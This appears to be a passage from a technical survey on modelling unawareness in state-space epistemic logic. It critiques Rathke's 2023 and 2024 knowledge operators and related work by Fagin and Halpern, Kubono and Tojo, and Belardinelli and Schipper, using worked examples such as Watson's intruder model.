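The three axioms allow a third possibility, in which we specify the events that the owner is aware of and leave out Ω. Suppose she has found out whether there will be a lawsuit, so her information is the partition {a, b}, {c, d}. In every state, she is aware of only these two events. The table shows five of the sixteen events, and the other eleven have X(E) = ∅ and U(E) = Ω.

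| Event E | In words | K(E) | X(E) | U(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | there is a lawsuit | {a, b} | {a, b} | ∅ |
| {c, d} | there is no lawsuit | {c, d} | {c, d} | ∅ |
| {a, c} | there is an innovation | ∅ | ∅ | Ω |
| {a, b, c} | there is a lawsuit or an innovation | {a, b} | ∅ | Ω |
| Ω | the certain event | Ω | ∅ | Ω |

The axioms are easy to check because U(E) is always either ∅ or Ω. If U(E) = ∅, plausibility and AU introspection hold trivially. If U(E) = Ω, the agent never explicitly knows E, so the event that she does not know E is Ω. She never explicitly knows Ω either, so plausibility holds. AU introspection holds because U(U(E)) = U(Ω) = Ω. KU introspection holds in both cases because she never explicitly knows ∅ or Ω.

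X also satisfies truth, positive introspection, and negative introspection for the events she is aware of. If we compute unawareness from X, using either the two-step or the infinite definition, we get U again. She always either knows {a, b} or knows that she does not know it, and likewise for {c, d}. For every other event, each term in the sequence is Ω.

So subtraction can satisfy all three axioms on a standard state space even when the agent is unaware of only some events. At state a, the owner knows that there is a lawsuit and is unaware of the innovation. Unlike Example 2 of the 1998 paper, this example has a clear interpretation, since she is aware of exactly the two events that concern the lawsuit.

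The drawback is that at state a she knows that there is a lawsuit but does not know that there either is one or is not, because she is aware of the lawsuit and of its absence but not of their disjunction. Monotonicity and weak necessitation both fail, so this is not a plausible model of a real business owner. In Fagin and Halpern's model she would know the tautology about the lawsuit and not the one about the innovation, but events cannot represent that difference.

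The axioms also do little to restrict the list itself. If awareness is the same in every state and P(ω) is never empty, the argument above works for any list that omits Ω. An owner who is aware of all fifteen other events satisfies the axioms, even though she has considered the lawsuit, the innovation and every combination of the two. So does an owner who is aware of {a, b} but not of its complement. Satisfying the axioms therefore does not show that a given U is a sensible account of what someone has overlooked.

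### Conclusions from premises she is unaware of

Another objection, independent of Ω, is that subtraction removes the events or sentences the agent is unaware of but leaves everything that follows from them. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, use a geometry exam to illustrate the problem.

Two students answer the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" about a diagram. The proof uses three facts that both have learned: the side ratios of a 30-60-90 triangle, the rule that an exterior angle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles, and the rule that angles opposite equal sides are equal. The last step concludes that x is 30 degrees from three premises: two sides are equal, the angles opposite them add up to 60 degrees, and angles opposite equal sides are equal.

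Student a has all three facts in mind and finishes the proof. Student b does not think of the exterior-angle rule, so she never considers that the two angles add up to 60 degrees and cannot answer the question. She still implicitly knows that x is 30 degrees, because implicit knowledge contains all the consequences of what she has learned. The exam question has made her aware of this proposition, so she explicitly knows it by Fagin and Halpern's definition.

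Kubono and Tojo trace this to a formula valid in Fagin and Halpern's logic. If an agent implicitly knows φ, implicitly knows that φ implies ψ, and is aware of ψ, then she explicitly knows ψ, even if she is unaware of φ. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, also rejects the account of explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness, and proposes a different semantics.

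In the exam, unawareness is a matter of attention. Kubono and Tojo illustrate this with a woman who knows the color of her smartphone but is not thinking about it while she reads a cookbook. Student b has the concepts she needs but does not think of the right rule. The objection also applies when the agent lacks the concept. Suppose the firm's owner has information that implies an innovation, and that an innovation would raise the share price. She has thought about the share price but never about the innovation. Subtracting what she is unaware of still leaves her with explicit knowledge that the price will rise, although she could give no reason for thinking so.

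Kubono and Tojo's repair changes the set of states that explicit knowledge depends on. They call two states awareness-indistinguishable for an agent if she is aware of the same propositions in both and those propositions have the same truth values in both. The states can then differ only in things she is unaware of. An agent explicitly knows φ if she is aware of φ and φ is true in every state reachable from the actual one. A state is reachable if a chain of steps, of any length, leads to it, where each step goes to a state that she cannot distinguish from the last using her information or that is awareness-indistinguishable from it.

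The model of the exam has three states. In w, the actual state, all the premises are true and x is 30 degrees. State v differs from w only in that the two angles do not add up to 60 degrees. The same is true of the angles in state u, but there x is not 30 degrees. Both students' information separates w from the other two states but does not separate v from u, because without the premise about the sum neither student has a proof.

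Student a is aware of everything, so from w she can reach only w, and she knows that x is 30 degrees. Student b is unaware of the premise about the sum, so she cannot distinguish w from v. From v she can reach u, where x is not 30 degrees, so she does not explicitly know the answer. She still explicitly knows that the two sides are equal, because this is true in all three states.

Explicit knowledge in this sense implies both implicit knowledge and awareness, but the converse fails. An agent who becomes aware of a proposition she implicitly knows may still not know it explicitly, since she may also need to become aware of the premises it follows from. If she is aware of all propositions, explicit and implicit knowledge coincide. Truth and positive introspection hold, and negative introspection holds for propositions she is aware of. She also explicitly knows every tautology she is aware of.

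The repair does not help with events. The states that student b can reach form a coarser partition than her information does. If we define explicit knowledge of events in the same way, it is the standard operator for the coarser partition minus what she is unaware of. This standard operator also satisfies necessitation, so U(E) ⊆ U(Ω) follows from the three axioms as before. Kubono and Tojo's logic, like Fagin and Halpern's, has partial unawareness because awareness applies to sentences.

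Even after this repair, the agent draws every conclusion that follows from premises she is aware of. Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada (2019), in *A formal model for Explicit Knowledge as Awareness-of plus Awareness-that*, drop this assumption. They distinguish being aware of a sentence (having it in mind) from being aware that it is true (having recognised its truth). Explicit knowledge requires both. An agent can explicitly know an implication and its antecedent, and have the consequent in mind, yet not explicitly know the consequent because she has not drawn the conclusion.

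In their model, what she has recognised as true is a list of events, while the sentences she has in mind depend on a list of basic propositions. If she recognises a sentence as true, she therefore recognises every logically equivalent sentence too, but she may explicitly know only one of them. She also need not know a tautology that she has in mind. This violates even the sentence version of weak necessitation, but the cause is her limited ability to reason, and a person with that limit need not lack any concept.

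### What implicit knowledge is

Subtracting unawareness also presupposes implicit knowledge to subtract it from, and Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret when unawareness means lack of conception. He compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. Some authors describe implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if she were aware of it. Schipper objects that becoming aware would change her state of mind, and she might then know something different.

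Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, present this dispute as a dinner conversation between scholars from several fields. The economist says that only explicit knowledge guides choices, and that implicit knowledge cannot be tested because asking the agent about a proposition makes the agent aware of it. The computer scientist replies that the designer of a distributed computer system may have a good idea of what information it contains, even if the system has not computed it yet. A psychologist then cites research on implicit bias, which suggests that things people are unaware of may affect their behavior, although parts of that research have failed to replicate.

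Belardinelli and Schipper instead start from explicit knowledge. Their model has a separate state space for each vocabulary, and the states the agent considers possible lie in the space for her own vocabulary. They add a second possibility correspondence for implicit knowledge, whose states can use the full vocabulary, and impose conditions that make the two consistent. Under these conditions, removing everything outside her vocabulary from the states she implicitly considers possible leaves exactly the states she explicitly considers possible. They prove that explicit knowledge of an event is implicit knowledge of it together with awareness of it, which is Fagin and Halpern's definition. They also show how to derive explicit knowledge from implicit knowledge and awareness.

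Explicit knowledge does not determine implicit knowledge, however. In one of their examples, two propositions, p and q, are both true, and the agent knows p and is unaware of q. If her implicit possibilities include both the state where q is true and the state where it is false, she implicitly knows no more than she does explicitly. If they include only the state where q is true, she implicitly knows q. Her explicit knowledge is the same in both cases.

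In both cases, she implicitly knows that she is unaware of q. Belardinelli and Schipper prove in general that U(E) equals the event that she implicitly knows U(E). Schipper had earlier found this property hard to interpret, since it has no counterpart for explicit knowledge. By KU introspection, the agent can never explicitly know U(E).

One of their consistency conditions requires that if two states become the same when we delete some vocabulary, the agent's implicit possibilities in those states also become the same. Suppose that each state records only which propositions are true, as in their examples. States w and v in the geometry exam then become the same if we delete the premise about the sum of the angles. But student b's information at w implies that x is 30 degrees, and at v it does not, so the condition rules out Kubono and Tojo's model.

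Belardinelli and Schipper can thus keep defining explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness, but only by assuming that the agent's implicit knowledge of matters she is aware of never depends on matters she is unaware of. This assumption is plausible if implicit knowledge only adds unfamiliar facts to what she has already worked out. It is much less plausible for a student who has learned a rule and needs it to answer a question, but does not think of it.

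## Rathke's 2023 operator: subtracting unawareness event by event

In models of explicit knowledge, the modeller supplies the agent's awareness separately. Rathke tries to avoid this by computing the standard knowledge operator K and the unawareness operator U from the same possibility correspondence P, and subtracting U from K. If this works, the standard model can describe an unaware agent using only Ω and P.

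### The paper's argument

Rathke's Theorem 1 states that necessitation fails for any knowledge operator if the agent is unaware of some event. He uses it to object to the last line of the 1998 proof, where Dekel and colleagues assume that the unaware agent knows Ω. Theorem 1 implies that an unaware agent never knows Ω. Rathke finds it curious that they dropped negative introspection but kept necessitation, since he thinks that unawareness violates both.

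He then defines a new operator, K₁, for every event E:

K₁(E) = K(E) \ U(E).

The idea is that the states where an agent knows E should not include any where she is unaware of E. His Theorem 2 states that K₁(E) = K(E) for every event except Ω, and that

K₁(Ω) = Ω \ U(Ω).

He calls this second equation R necessitation. It reduces to ordinary necessitation if the agent is never unaware of anything. Rathke also says that U(Ω) is the union of the sets U(E) over all events E.

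Finally, he repeats the 1998 proof with K₁ in place of K.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | AU introspection |
| U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K₁¬K₁(U(E)) | plausibility |
| ¬K₁¬K₁(U(E)) = ¬K₁(Ω) | KU introspection |
| ¬K₁(Ω) = U(Ω) | R necessitation |

In the original proof, necessitation makes ¬K(Ω) empty, so U(E) must be empty too. With Rathke's operator, the last line is U(Ω) instead, so it follows only that U(E) ⊆ U(Ω). Rathke concludes that the new operator preserves unawareness and makes the model consistent.

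These steps do not conflict with the 1998 theorem, since Dekel and colleagues derive the same inclusion, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), before they use necessitation. The important questions are whether Rathke's definition produces an operator that satisfies the axioms, and what else the agent then knows.

### Does unawareness violate necessitation?

The first half of Rathke's proof of Theorem 1 correctly shows that negative introspection implies necessitation. The agent never knows the impossible event, so ¬K(∅) = Ω. If negative introspection holds, then ¬K(∅) ⊆ K(¬K(∅)), so Ω ⊆ K(Ω).

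Rathke then observes that an unaware agent violates negative introspection, and concludes that she violates necessitation. This does not follow, because negative introspection is sufficient for necessitation but not necessary. Watson's model is a counterexample to Theorem 1. Watson is unaware of the human intruder in the silent state, since U({a}) = {c}, but necessitation holds, since K(Ω) = Ω.

The proof also treats negative introspection as a single property that an agent has or lacks, although it can hold for one event and fail for another. Modica and Rustichini point out that, under their two-step definition, negative introspection about a proposition is equivalent to awareness of it. In Watson's model, negative introspection fails for {a}, {b}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, and holds for ∅, {c} and Ω. The proof uses it only for ∅, where it is equivalent to K(Ω) = Ω as long as the agent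 never knows ∅. So Watson's unawareness of {a} does not affect the one case the proof needs.

Rathke also gives an informal reason. He suggests that if we assume necessitation, the agent uses negative introspection to learn about all the states, so her possibility correspondence becomes a partition and her unawareness disappears. But Watson knows Ω in the silent state, and P(c) is still {a, b, c}. Knowing Ω only means knowing that one of the states holds. Tada (2024), in *AU Introspection and Symmetry under non-trivial unawareness*, distinguishes this from knowing everything, which would require K({ω}) = {ω} for every state ω. Watson does not meet that condition, because he does not know {c} at c.

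Rathke calls necessitation a "partitional property" in the 2023 paper, but his later papers treat it differently. Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, notes that it follows directly from the definition of the standard K, so it holds for every P. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, describes it as independent of the other axioms. It is independent of truth, monotonicity and positive introspection, but not of negative introspection, because the correct half of the 2023 proof derives necessitation from negative introspection and truth.

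Theorem 1 becomes correct if we add the three axioms as assumptions. It is then the 1998 theorem stated in reverse.

The axioms must also hold in every state. Fritz and Lederman give a model with three states, α, ω₁ and ω₂, in which K comes from a possibility correspondence and so satisfies necessitation. They specify unawareness directly, making the agent unaware, at α and ω₁, of each event that contains ω₁ but not ω₂. All three axioms hold at α, where she is unaware of {α, ω₁} and still knows Ω.

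### Taken literally, the definition changes nothing

Rathke's argument can still succeed without Theorem 1 if K₁ works as he intends. But the definition does not specify which U(Ω) to subtract, and that choice determines whether K₁ differs from K.

The obvious choice is to compute U from K by the infinite definition, as Rathke does at the start of his paper. The first term in the intersection that defines U(E) is ¬K(E), so U(E) contains no state in K(E), and subtracting it from K(E) removes nothing. Rathke uses this fact to show that K₁(E) = K(E) for events other than Ω. The equality also holds for Ω, because ¬K(Ω) = ∅ makes U(Ω) empty, so K₁(Ω) = Ω. K₁ is therefore identical to K when U is defined this way.

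Subtracting unawareness has an effect in Fagin and Halpern's model because an agent there can implicitly know something she is unaware of. This cannot happen when U is computed from K, because being unaware of E then includes not knowing E.

The paper's other claims also fail on this reading. In Watson's model, U({a}) = {c} is not a subset of U(Ω) = ∅. Rathke says AU introspection holds for all events other than Ω, but in Watson's model it fails for {a}. He also claims symmetry for these events, but states in a footnote that unawareness under the infinite definition cannot be symmetric unless it is empty. Watson's U is symmetric and not empty, so the footnote is wrong.

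### If U comes from K₁, the definition is circular

In some of his calculations Rathke applies ¬K₁ repeatedly instead of ¬K. This suggests that the unawareness he subtracts is the unawareness that results from the new operator. If we write U₁ for the unawareness operator computed from K₁, the definition becomes

K₁(E) = K(E) \ U₁(E), where U₁(E) = ¬K₁(E) ∩ ¬K₁¬K₁(E) ∩ …

K₁ and U₁ are now defined in terms of each other, which gives an equation that may have one solution, several or none.

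Following Rathke's Theorem 2, we change only the entry for Ω. Let X be the unknown set U₁(Ω), so that K₁(Ω) = Ω \ X. The first term in the sequence for Ω is then ¬K₁(Ω) = X, and applying ¬K₁ repeatedly gives the rest. X is a solution if the intersection of all the terms equals X. Watson's model has eight candidates for X.

| X | Terms of the sequence | Intersection | Solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
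| ∅ | ∅, Ω, ∅, Ω, … | ∅ | yes |
| {a} | {a}, {b, c}, {a, c}, … | ∅ | no |
| {b} | {b}, {a, c}, {b, c}, … | ∅ | no |
| {c} | {c}, Ω, {c}, Ω, … | {c} | yes |
| {a, b} | {a, b}, {c}, Ω, … | ∅ | no |
| {a, c} | {a, c}, {b, c}, {a, c}, … | {c} | no |
| {b, c} | {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, c}, … | {c} | no |
| Ω | Ω, Ω, Ω, … | Ω | yes |

The solution ∅ gives the standard operator. With the solution {c}, Watson does not know Ω in the silent state. With the solution Ω, he never knows Ω, and when he hears the dog bark, he knows that there is a human intruder but is unaware of "no intruder", because U₁({c}) is also Ω.

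The equation has at least two solutions in every model, X = ∅ and X = Ω, even if P is a partition. If X = ∅, the sequence starts with ∅, and if X = Ω, every term is Ω. The equation therefore allows Ann, who can hear rain but not sun or snow, to be either fully aware or unaware of Ω in all weathers. Without a rule for choosing a solution, the equation does not define an operator.

### Collecting the unawareness of every event

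Rathke's remark that U(Ω) is the union of all the sets U(E) supplies such a rule. He derives the remark with the help of Theorem 1, so it has no proof, but we can adopt it as a definition. We first compute U from the standard K and let W be the union of all the sets U(E). These are the states where the agent is unaware of at least one event. Then we set

K₁(Ω) = Ω \ W, and K₁(E) = K(E) for every other event.

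Finally, we compute U₁ from K₁ by the infinite definition. Nothing is circular now, because W comes from K.

In Watson's model W = {c}, so K₁(Ω) = {a, b}. This is the altered model from the discussion of the 1998 theorem, in which Watson, in the silent state, knows nothing and is unaware of all eight events. For example, Watson never knows {c}, so the first term of the sequence for {c} is Ω. The next term is ¬K₁(Ω) = {c}, whereas the standard K would give ∅. The terms then alternate between Ω and {c}, so U₁({c}) = {c}.

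Tada uses this operator as an example of knowledge that satisfies monotonicity, truth and positive introspection but not necessitation. The operator also satisfies AU introspection and symmetry, which he proves are equivalent for operators with these three properties under the two-step definition of unawareness.

He also uses an example about COVID-19 to suggest how an agent could fail to know Ω. When she has a fever, she wonders whether she is infected. In states where she has no fever, she forgets that the disease exists and does not know Ω. But Tada assumes monotonicity, so in those states she knows nothing, not even that she has no fever.

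### The axioms hold in every finite model

The result for Watson holds more generally. If Ω is finite, P satisfies truth and positive introspection, and W is defined as the union, then K₁ and U₁ satisfy all three axioms.

We first need to show that the agent never knows W. Rathke infers this from the fact that the agent never knows any individual U(E), but this does not follow, because someone can know that one of several events has happened without knowing which. For any state ω, we can choose a state s in P(ω), the set of states she considers possible at ω, so that P(s) has as few members as possible. By positive introspection, every state t in P(s) is also in P(ω), and P(t) ⊆ P(s). Since P(s) is as small as possible, P(t) = P(s), so she considers the same states possible at every state in P(s). At s, she therefore either knows any given event or knows that she does not know it, so she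 is aware of everything and s is not in W. Since she considers s possible at ω, she does not know W at ω.

Next, U₁(E) ⊆ W for every event E. If E = Ω, the first term in the sequence is W. For any other event, the sequences for K and K₁ agree until one of the terms is Ω. If no term is Ω, then U₁(E) = U(E), which lies inside W. If some term is Ω, the next term of the K₁ sequence is ¬K₁(Ω) = W.

The axioms now follow:

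- Plausibility holds because the infinite definition includes both of its conditions.
- KU introspection holds because U₁(E) lies inside W. If the agent knew U₁(E), she would know W by the monotonicity of K.
- AU introspection holds because she never knows U₁(E), so the sequence for U₁(E) is Ω, W, Ω, W, and so on. Hence U₁(U₁(E)) = W, which contains U₁(E).

On this reading, Rathke's construction produces unawareness that satisfies the 1998 axioms, but only if the model has some unawareness to start with. In Geanakoplos's ozone model every U(E) is empty, and Rathke gives the calculation in a footnote as an example of how necessitation makes unawareness vanish. W is then empty too and K₁ is the same as K, so his repair does not restore unawareness in that example.

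The argument also requires Ω to be finite, but Rathke applies his operator to infinite state spaces too. He proposes that if there is always something new to learn, U(Ω) is infinite and K₁(Ω) is finite. Suppose someone tosses a coin forever, and each state is the record of the results so far. The agent considers possible the current record and every longer record that begins with it. Let r be the current record and E the event that the record begins with r followed by heads. At r she does not know E. If the next toss is heads, she will know E, and if it is tails, she will know that she does not know E. Since she considers both outcomes possible, she does not know at r that she does not know E, and the same holds at every further level of not knowing that she does not know. So she is unaware of E at r.

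The same argument applies to every record, so W = Ω and K₁(Ω) = ∅. This agrees with Rathke's description, since the empty set is finite, but it means she never knows Ω, however many tosses she sees. Because W = Ω, she always knows W under the standard K even though she never knows any individual U(E), so Rathke's inference about W fails.

### A model where Watson still knows something

In Watson's model, K₁ satisfies the axioms only because it gives him no knowledge at c. To see whether this always happens, we can add a fourth state d, in which the house is on fire and there is no intruder. Watson cannot miss a fire, so P(d) = {d}. In the other states he can see that there is no fire, and as before, P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}.

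Let K be the standard operator. At a, b and d, Watson knows exactly the events that contain the true state. At c, he knows an event only if it contains a, b and c. So K(E) = E if E contains a, b and c, and otherwise K(E) is E without c.

He is unaware of {a} at c, just as before. Since K({a}) = {a}, he does not know {a} in {b, c, d}. He knows {b, c, d} only in {b, d}, so at a and c he does not know that he does not know {a}. The terms then alternate between {b, c, d} and {a, c}, and only c is in both, so U({a}) = {c}. U(E) is also {c} for every other event that contains exactly one of a and b, and it is empty for all remaining events. Therefore W = {c} and K₁(Ω) = {a, b, d}.

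The table shows nine of the sixteen events. The other seven, like {a}, each contain exactly one of a and b and have U₁(E) = {c}.

| Event E | In words | K₁(E) | U₁(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | the impossible event | ∅ | {c} |
| {a} | a human intruder | {a} | {c} |
| {c} | neither an intruder nor a fire | ∅ | {c} |
| {d} | a fire | {d} | ∅ |
| {a, b} | some intruder | {a, b} | ∅ |
| {c, d} | no intruder | {d} | ∅ |
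| {a, b, c} | no fire | {a, b, c} | ∅ |
| {a, b, d} | an intruder or a fire | {a, b, d} | {c} |
| Ω | the certain event | {a, b, d} | {c} |

All three axioms hold. Each U₁(E) is either ∅ or {c}, and Watson never knows either event, so KU introspection holds. Since U₁({c}) = {c}, AU introspection holds too. Truth, positive introspection and symmetry also hold.

This time, Watson knows at c that there is no fire but is unaware of the human intruder. So Rathke's operator can satisfy the axioms on an ordinary state space, with a simple explanation for P, while the agent knows some things and is unaware of others.

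But monotonicity and weak necessitation both fail, as the 1998 theorems imply they must. At c, Watson knows {a, b, c} but not its superset Ω, which violates monotonicity. He knows that there is no fire, but not that there either is a fire or is not. He is also aware of {d}, the fire, without knowing Ω, which violates weak necessitation.

The pattern of awareness is also odd. At c, Watson is aware of "some intruder" and of "a fire", but not of "an intruder or a fire". His awareness of "some intruder" also depends on the absence of a fire, although seeing that the house is not burning should not make anyone aware of burglars. At c he does not know {a, b}, and he does not know that he does not know it. The event that he does not know that he does not know {a, b} is {a, b, c}, the event that there is no fire. He knows this event at c, so the infinite definition counts him as aware of {a, b}.

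Whether K₁ keeps monotonicity depends on P(ω) in the states in W. If P(ω) = Ω in all of them, as in the three-state model, the agent knows only Ω there under K and nothing under K₁, so monotonicity holds. If P(ω) is smaller in one of them, she still knows P(ω) there under K₁ but no longer knows Ω, so monotonicity fails. Watson's thoughts about intruders are the same in both models. He keeps some knowledge in the second only because the modeller included a state that he can rule out.

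Tada left it to future work to find an operator, built from a standard possibility correspondence, that drops only necessitation. K₁ is such an operator in the three-state model but not in the four-state one.

Contrary to what Rathke says, K₁ does not refute the accepted view that no possibility correspondence can induce an operator without necessitation. That view is about the standard definition of knowledge, whereas K₁ depends on both P and an extra rule about Ω. At c, Watson considers only a, b and c possible, and Ω holds in all of them, so he knows Ω under the standard definition but not under K₁.

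### Comparison with Example 2

The four-state model has nearly the same structure as Example 2, the operator that Dekel and colleagues constructed entry by entry. Their operator also comes from a possibility correspondence, P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, c}, for every event except Ω. The standard operator for this correspondence gives K(Ω) = Ω, while Example 2 has K(Ω) = {a, b}. In both models, an otherwise standard agent fails to know Ω in the one state where she is unaware of something.

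However, Rathke's method would not produce Example 2. With P(c) = {a, c}, every U(E) is empty under the infinite definition, so W is empty and K₁ = K. Under the two-step definition, the agent is unaware of {a} and of {a, b} at c. If we use that definition to build W, then W = {c}, and subtracting W from K(Ω) gives exactly the knowledge operator in Example 2.

The two models also treat Ω differently. In Example 2, Dekel and colleagues choose U directly and let the agent be aware of Ω in every state, although at c she does not know Ω and does not know that she does not know it. In the four-state model, U₁ is derived from K₁, and Watson is unaware of Ω at c. The general limit on subtraction requires this of an agent who is unaware of any event. His unawareness of Ω explains why he does not know it, but the story of the dog and the cat does not explain why a man who can see that there is no fire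 should be unaware that there either is a fire or is not.

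## Rathke's 2024 operator: removing states where nothing is considered possible

K₁ needs a special rule for Ω, because under the standard definition the agent always knows Ω. In *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke drops that rule and instead allows P(ω) to be empty, which he takes to mean that the agent is unaware at ω. In the abstract, he presents the operator as a possible solution to the result that "an unaware agent must be aware of everything". *Finance Research Letters* published the paper online in December 2024 and in volume 72 in 2025.

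### Considering no state possible

An empty P(ω) causes trouble for the standard operator, because an agent who considers no state possible then knows every event. Dekel and Gul's extra axiom, K(∅) = ∅, forbids empty sets for this reason. Rathke keeps them and changes the definition of knowledge:

K₂(E) = {ω : ∅ ≠ P(ω) ⊆ E}.

Let D be the set of states where P(ω) is empty. In these states the agent knows everything under K and nothing under K₂. In all other states the two operators agree, so

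K₂(E) = K(E) \ D.

D equals K(∅), because only an empty P(ω) is a subset of the empty event. K₂ therefore removes the states where the agent would otherwise know a contradiction.

Suppose we add a fourth state to the example of Ann, who can hear rain from her windowless room but not sun or snow. In this state she has fainted, and P(faint) = ∅. Under the standard operator K, the unconscious Ann knows both that it is raining and that it is not, while under K₂ she knows neither. K({rain, snow}) is {rain, faint}, while K₂({rain, snow}) is {rain}, and K₂(Ω) is {sun, rain, snow}. K₂ is clearly the better description of someone who has fainted.

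But K₂ differs from K only if some P(ω) is empty, which cannot happen if P satisfies truth, because ω is then always in P(ω). K₂ therefore leaves Watson's original model and Geanakoplos's ozone model unchanged. In the silent state, Watson considers all three states possible, so D is empty, K₂ = K, and he is still aware of being unaware of the human intruder.

To apply the new operator to Watson, the modeller has to replace P(c) = {a, b, c} with P(c) = ∅. K₂ then equals K₁ as computed from Watson's original P. Under both, Watson knows nothing at c and is unaware of all eight events there. Rathke's two papers therefore reach the same result in this model, although Watson considers every state possible at c in one and no state possible in the other.

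In the examples that motivated non-partitional models, unawareness makes P(ω) too large, as it does for Watson in the silent state, whereas in D unawareness makes P(ω) empty. Normally a smaller P(ω) means better information, since an agent who narrows {a, b} down to {a} learns which state holds. Under K₂, however, an agent whose P(ω) shrinks from {a} to ∅ loses everything she knew. This is reasonable if the empty set stands for the absence of any thought, but it means that a smaller P(ω) no longer always represents better information.

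### The core set and the wider set

We can compute unawareness from K₂ by the infinite definition, which gives an operator U₂. In the states in D the agent knows nothing, so she does not know E, does not know that she does not know E, and so on. Every term in the sequence therefore contains D, whatever E is. For E = Ω, the term at the start of the sequence is ¬K₂(Ω), which is D itself, so

U₂(Ω) = D ⊆ U₂(E).

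Rathke separates this core set, D, from the wider set U₂(E). In D, the agent is unaware because she considers nothing possible. U₂(E) can also contain states where she considers some states possible but fails negative introspection about E at every level, as Watson does about the human intruder.

This avoids the circularity of the 2023 definition, because the modeller can read D directly off P before computing any unawareness. K₂ also satisfies the equation that Rathke wrote down in 2023. Since U₂(E) contains D and no state in K₂(E), removing it from K(E) leaves exactly K₂(E):

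K₂(E) = K(E) \ U₂(E).

K₂, however, reverses the relation between Ω and other events. Under K₁, with W defined as the union of the sets U(E), an agent who is unaware of any event is also unaware of Ω, whereas under K₂, an agent who is unaware of Ω is also unaware of every other event. By the general limit on subtraction, the three axioms require U(E) ⊆ U(Ω). Since U₂(Ω) ⊆ U₂(E), U₂ can satisfy the axioms only if U₂(E) = D for every E.

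### What each property requires

Some properties of K₂ hold for every P, and others need conditions.

| Property | Statement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| R necessitation | K₂(Ω) = Ω \ U₂(Ω) | nothing |
| Monotonicity | if E ⊆ F then K₂(E) ⊆ K₂(F) | nothing |
| Conjunction | K₂(E) ∩ K₂(F) = K₂(E ∩ F) | nothing |
| Weak necessitation | A₂(E) ⊆ K₂(Ω) | nothing |
| Plausibility | U₂(E) ⊆ ¬K₂(E) ∩ ¬K₂¬K₂(E) | nothing |
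| Truth | K₂(E) ⊆ E | if P(ω) is not empty, it contains ω |
| Positive introspection | K₂(E) ⊆ K₂(K₂(E)) | if ω′ ∈ P(ω), then ∅ ≠ P(ω′) ⊆ P(ω) |
| KU introspection | K₂(U₂(E)) = ∅ | truth is enough |
| AU introspection | U₂(E) ⊆ U₂(U₂(E)) | given truth, U₂(E) = D for every E |

R necessitation is the equation U₂(Ω) = D in another form, and ordinary necessitation holds only if D is empty. Monotonicity and conjunction survive because the condition that P(ω) is not empty does not depend on E. Weak necessitation holds because A₂(E), the complement of U₂(E), contains no state in D, and the agent knows Ω in every state outside D. Plausibility is part of the infinite definition.

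Negative introspection fails at every state in D because the agent knows no events there, including the event that she does not know a given event. This failure is harmless, because negative introspection is expected to fail under any account of unawareness.

Truth is weaker here than for the standard operator. It requires only that if the agent considers any state possible, she also considers the true state possible. Without this condition, K₂ allows her to know that she is unaware of Ω, which violates KU introspection. For example, suppose there are two states, a and c, with P(a) = {c} and P(c) = ∅. Then U₂(Ω) = {c}, and at a she is certain that she is in c. Truth rules this out, because every non-empty P(ω) then contains ω, which is outside D. In 2026, Rathke derived the same conclusion, that the agent never knows ¬K(Ω), from truth and monotonicity without using P.

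Truth gives KU introspection for every other event too, by van Zandt's argument, since K₂ is monotone and U₂ is plausible. AU introspection then becomes easy to test. If the agent never knows U₂(E), the event that she does not know it is Ω, and the event that she does not know Ω is D. The sequence for U₂(E) alternates between Ω and D, so

U₂(U₂(E)) = D.

AU introspection requires U₂(E) to lie inside this set, so it holds in the core and fails at every other state where the agent is unaware of something.

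The properties that need no conditions also characterize exactly the operators that Rathke's definition can produce. If Ω is finite and an operator K satisfies conjunction and K(∅) = ∅, we can recover P from K as we would from a standard knowledge operator, except that we set P(ω) = ∅ wherever the agent knows no event. Applying K₂ to this P gives back K. So Rathke's definition produces every operator generated by a possibility correspondence without empty sets, plus those that differ only by having states where the agent knows nothing.

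Whenever P meets the conditions for truth and positive introspection and D is not empty, K₂ has truth, monotonicity and positive introspection but not necessitation. Rathke, who cites Tada's paper, thus provides the operator Tada was looking for, one that drops only necessitation.

### A sleeping Watson

Rathke lists truth and positive introspection among the properties of his operator, but the example in his paper violates positive introspection. It has four states, with P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = ∅ and P(d) = Ω. A slightly changed version of Watson's night fits this example. A human breaks in at a and a dog at b, and Watson learns this from the noise. Nobody breaks in at c or d. At c, Watson is in a dreamless sleep. At d, he is awake and, as before, draws no conclusion from the silence, so the silent state in which he misses the clue is d, not c as in the original model.

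At a and b, Watson knows every event that contains the true state. At d he knows only Ω, and at c he knows nothing. The table shows six of the sixteen events.

| Event E | In words | K(E) | K₂(E) | U₂(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | the impossible event | {c} | ∅ | {c} |
| {a} | a human intruder | {a, c} | {a} | {c, d} |
| {a, b} | some intruder | {a, b, c} | {a, b} | {c} |
| {c, d} | no intruder | {c} | ∅ | {c} |
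| {a, b, d} | Watson is awake | {a, b, c} | {a, b} | {c} |
| Ω | the certain event | Ω | {a, b, d} | {c} |

Applying ¬K₂ repeatedly, as we did with ¬K in the original model, gives U₂(E) = {c, d} for each of the eight events that contain exactly one of a and b. For the other eight, U₂(E) = {c}.

Positive introspection fails for Ω. Watson knows Ω in {a, b, d}, but he knows {a, b, d} only in {a, b}:

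K₂(Ω) = {a, b, d}, K₂(K₂(Ω)) = {a, b}.

So at d Watson knows Ω without knowing that he knows it, because P(d) contains c. This means that while he lies awake, he thinks he might be in a dreamless sleep.

Setting P(d) = {a, b, d} fixes this. Watson now reasons that he considers some states possible, so he cannot be in the state where he considers none possible. K₂({a, b, d}) becomes {a, b, d}, positive introspection holds for every event, and truth still holds. The condition in the table above requires this change because under it the agent cannot consider any state in D possible.

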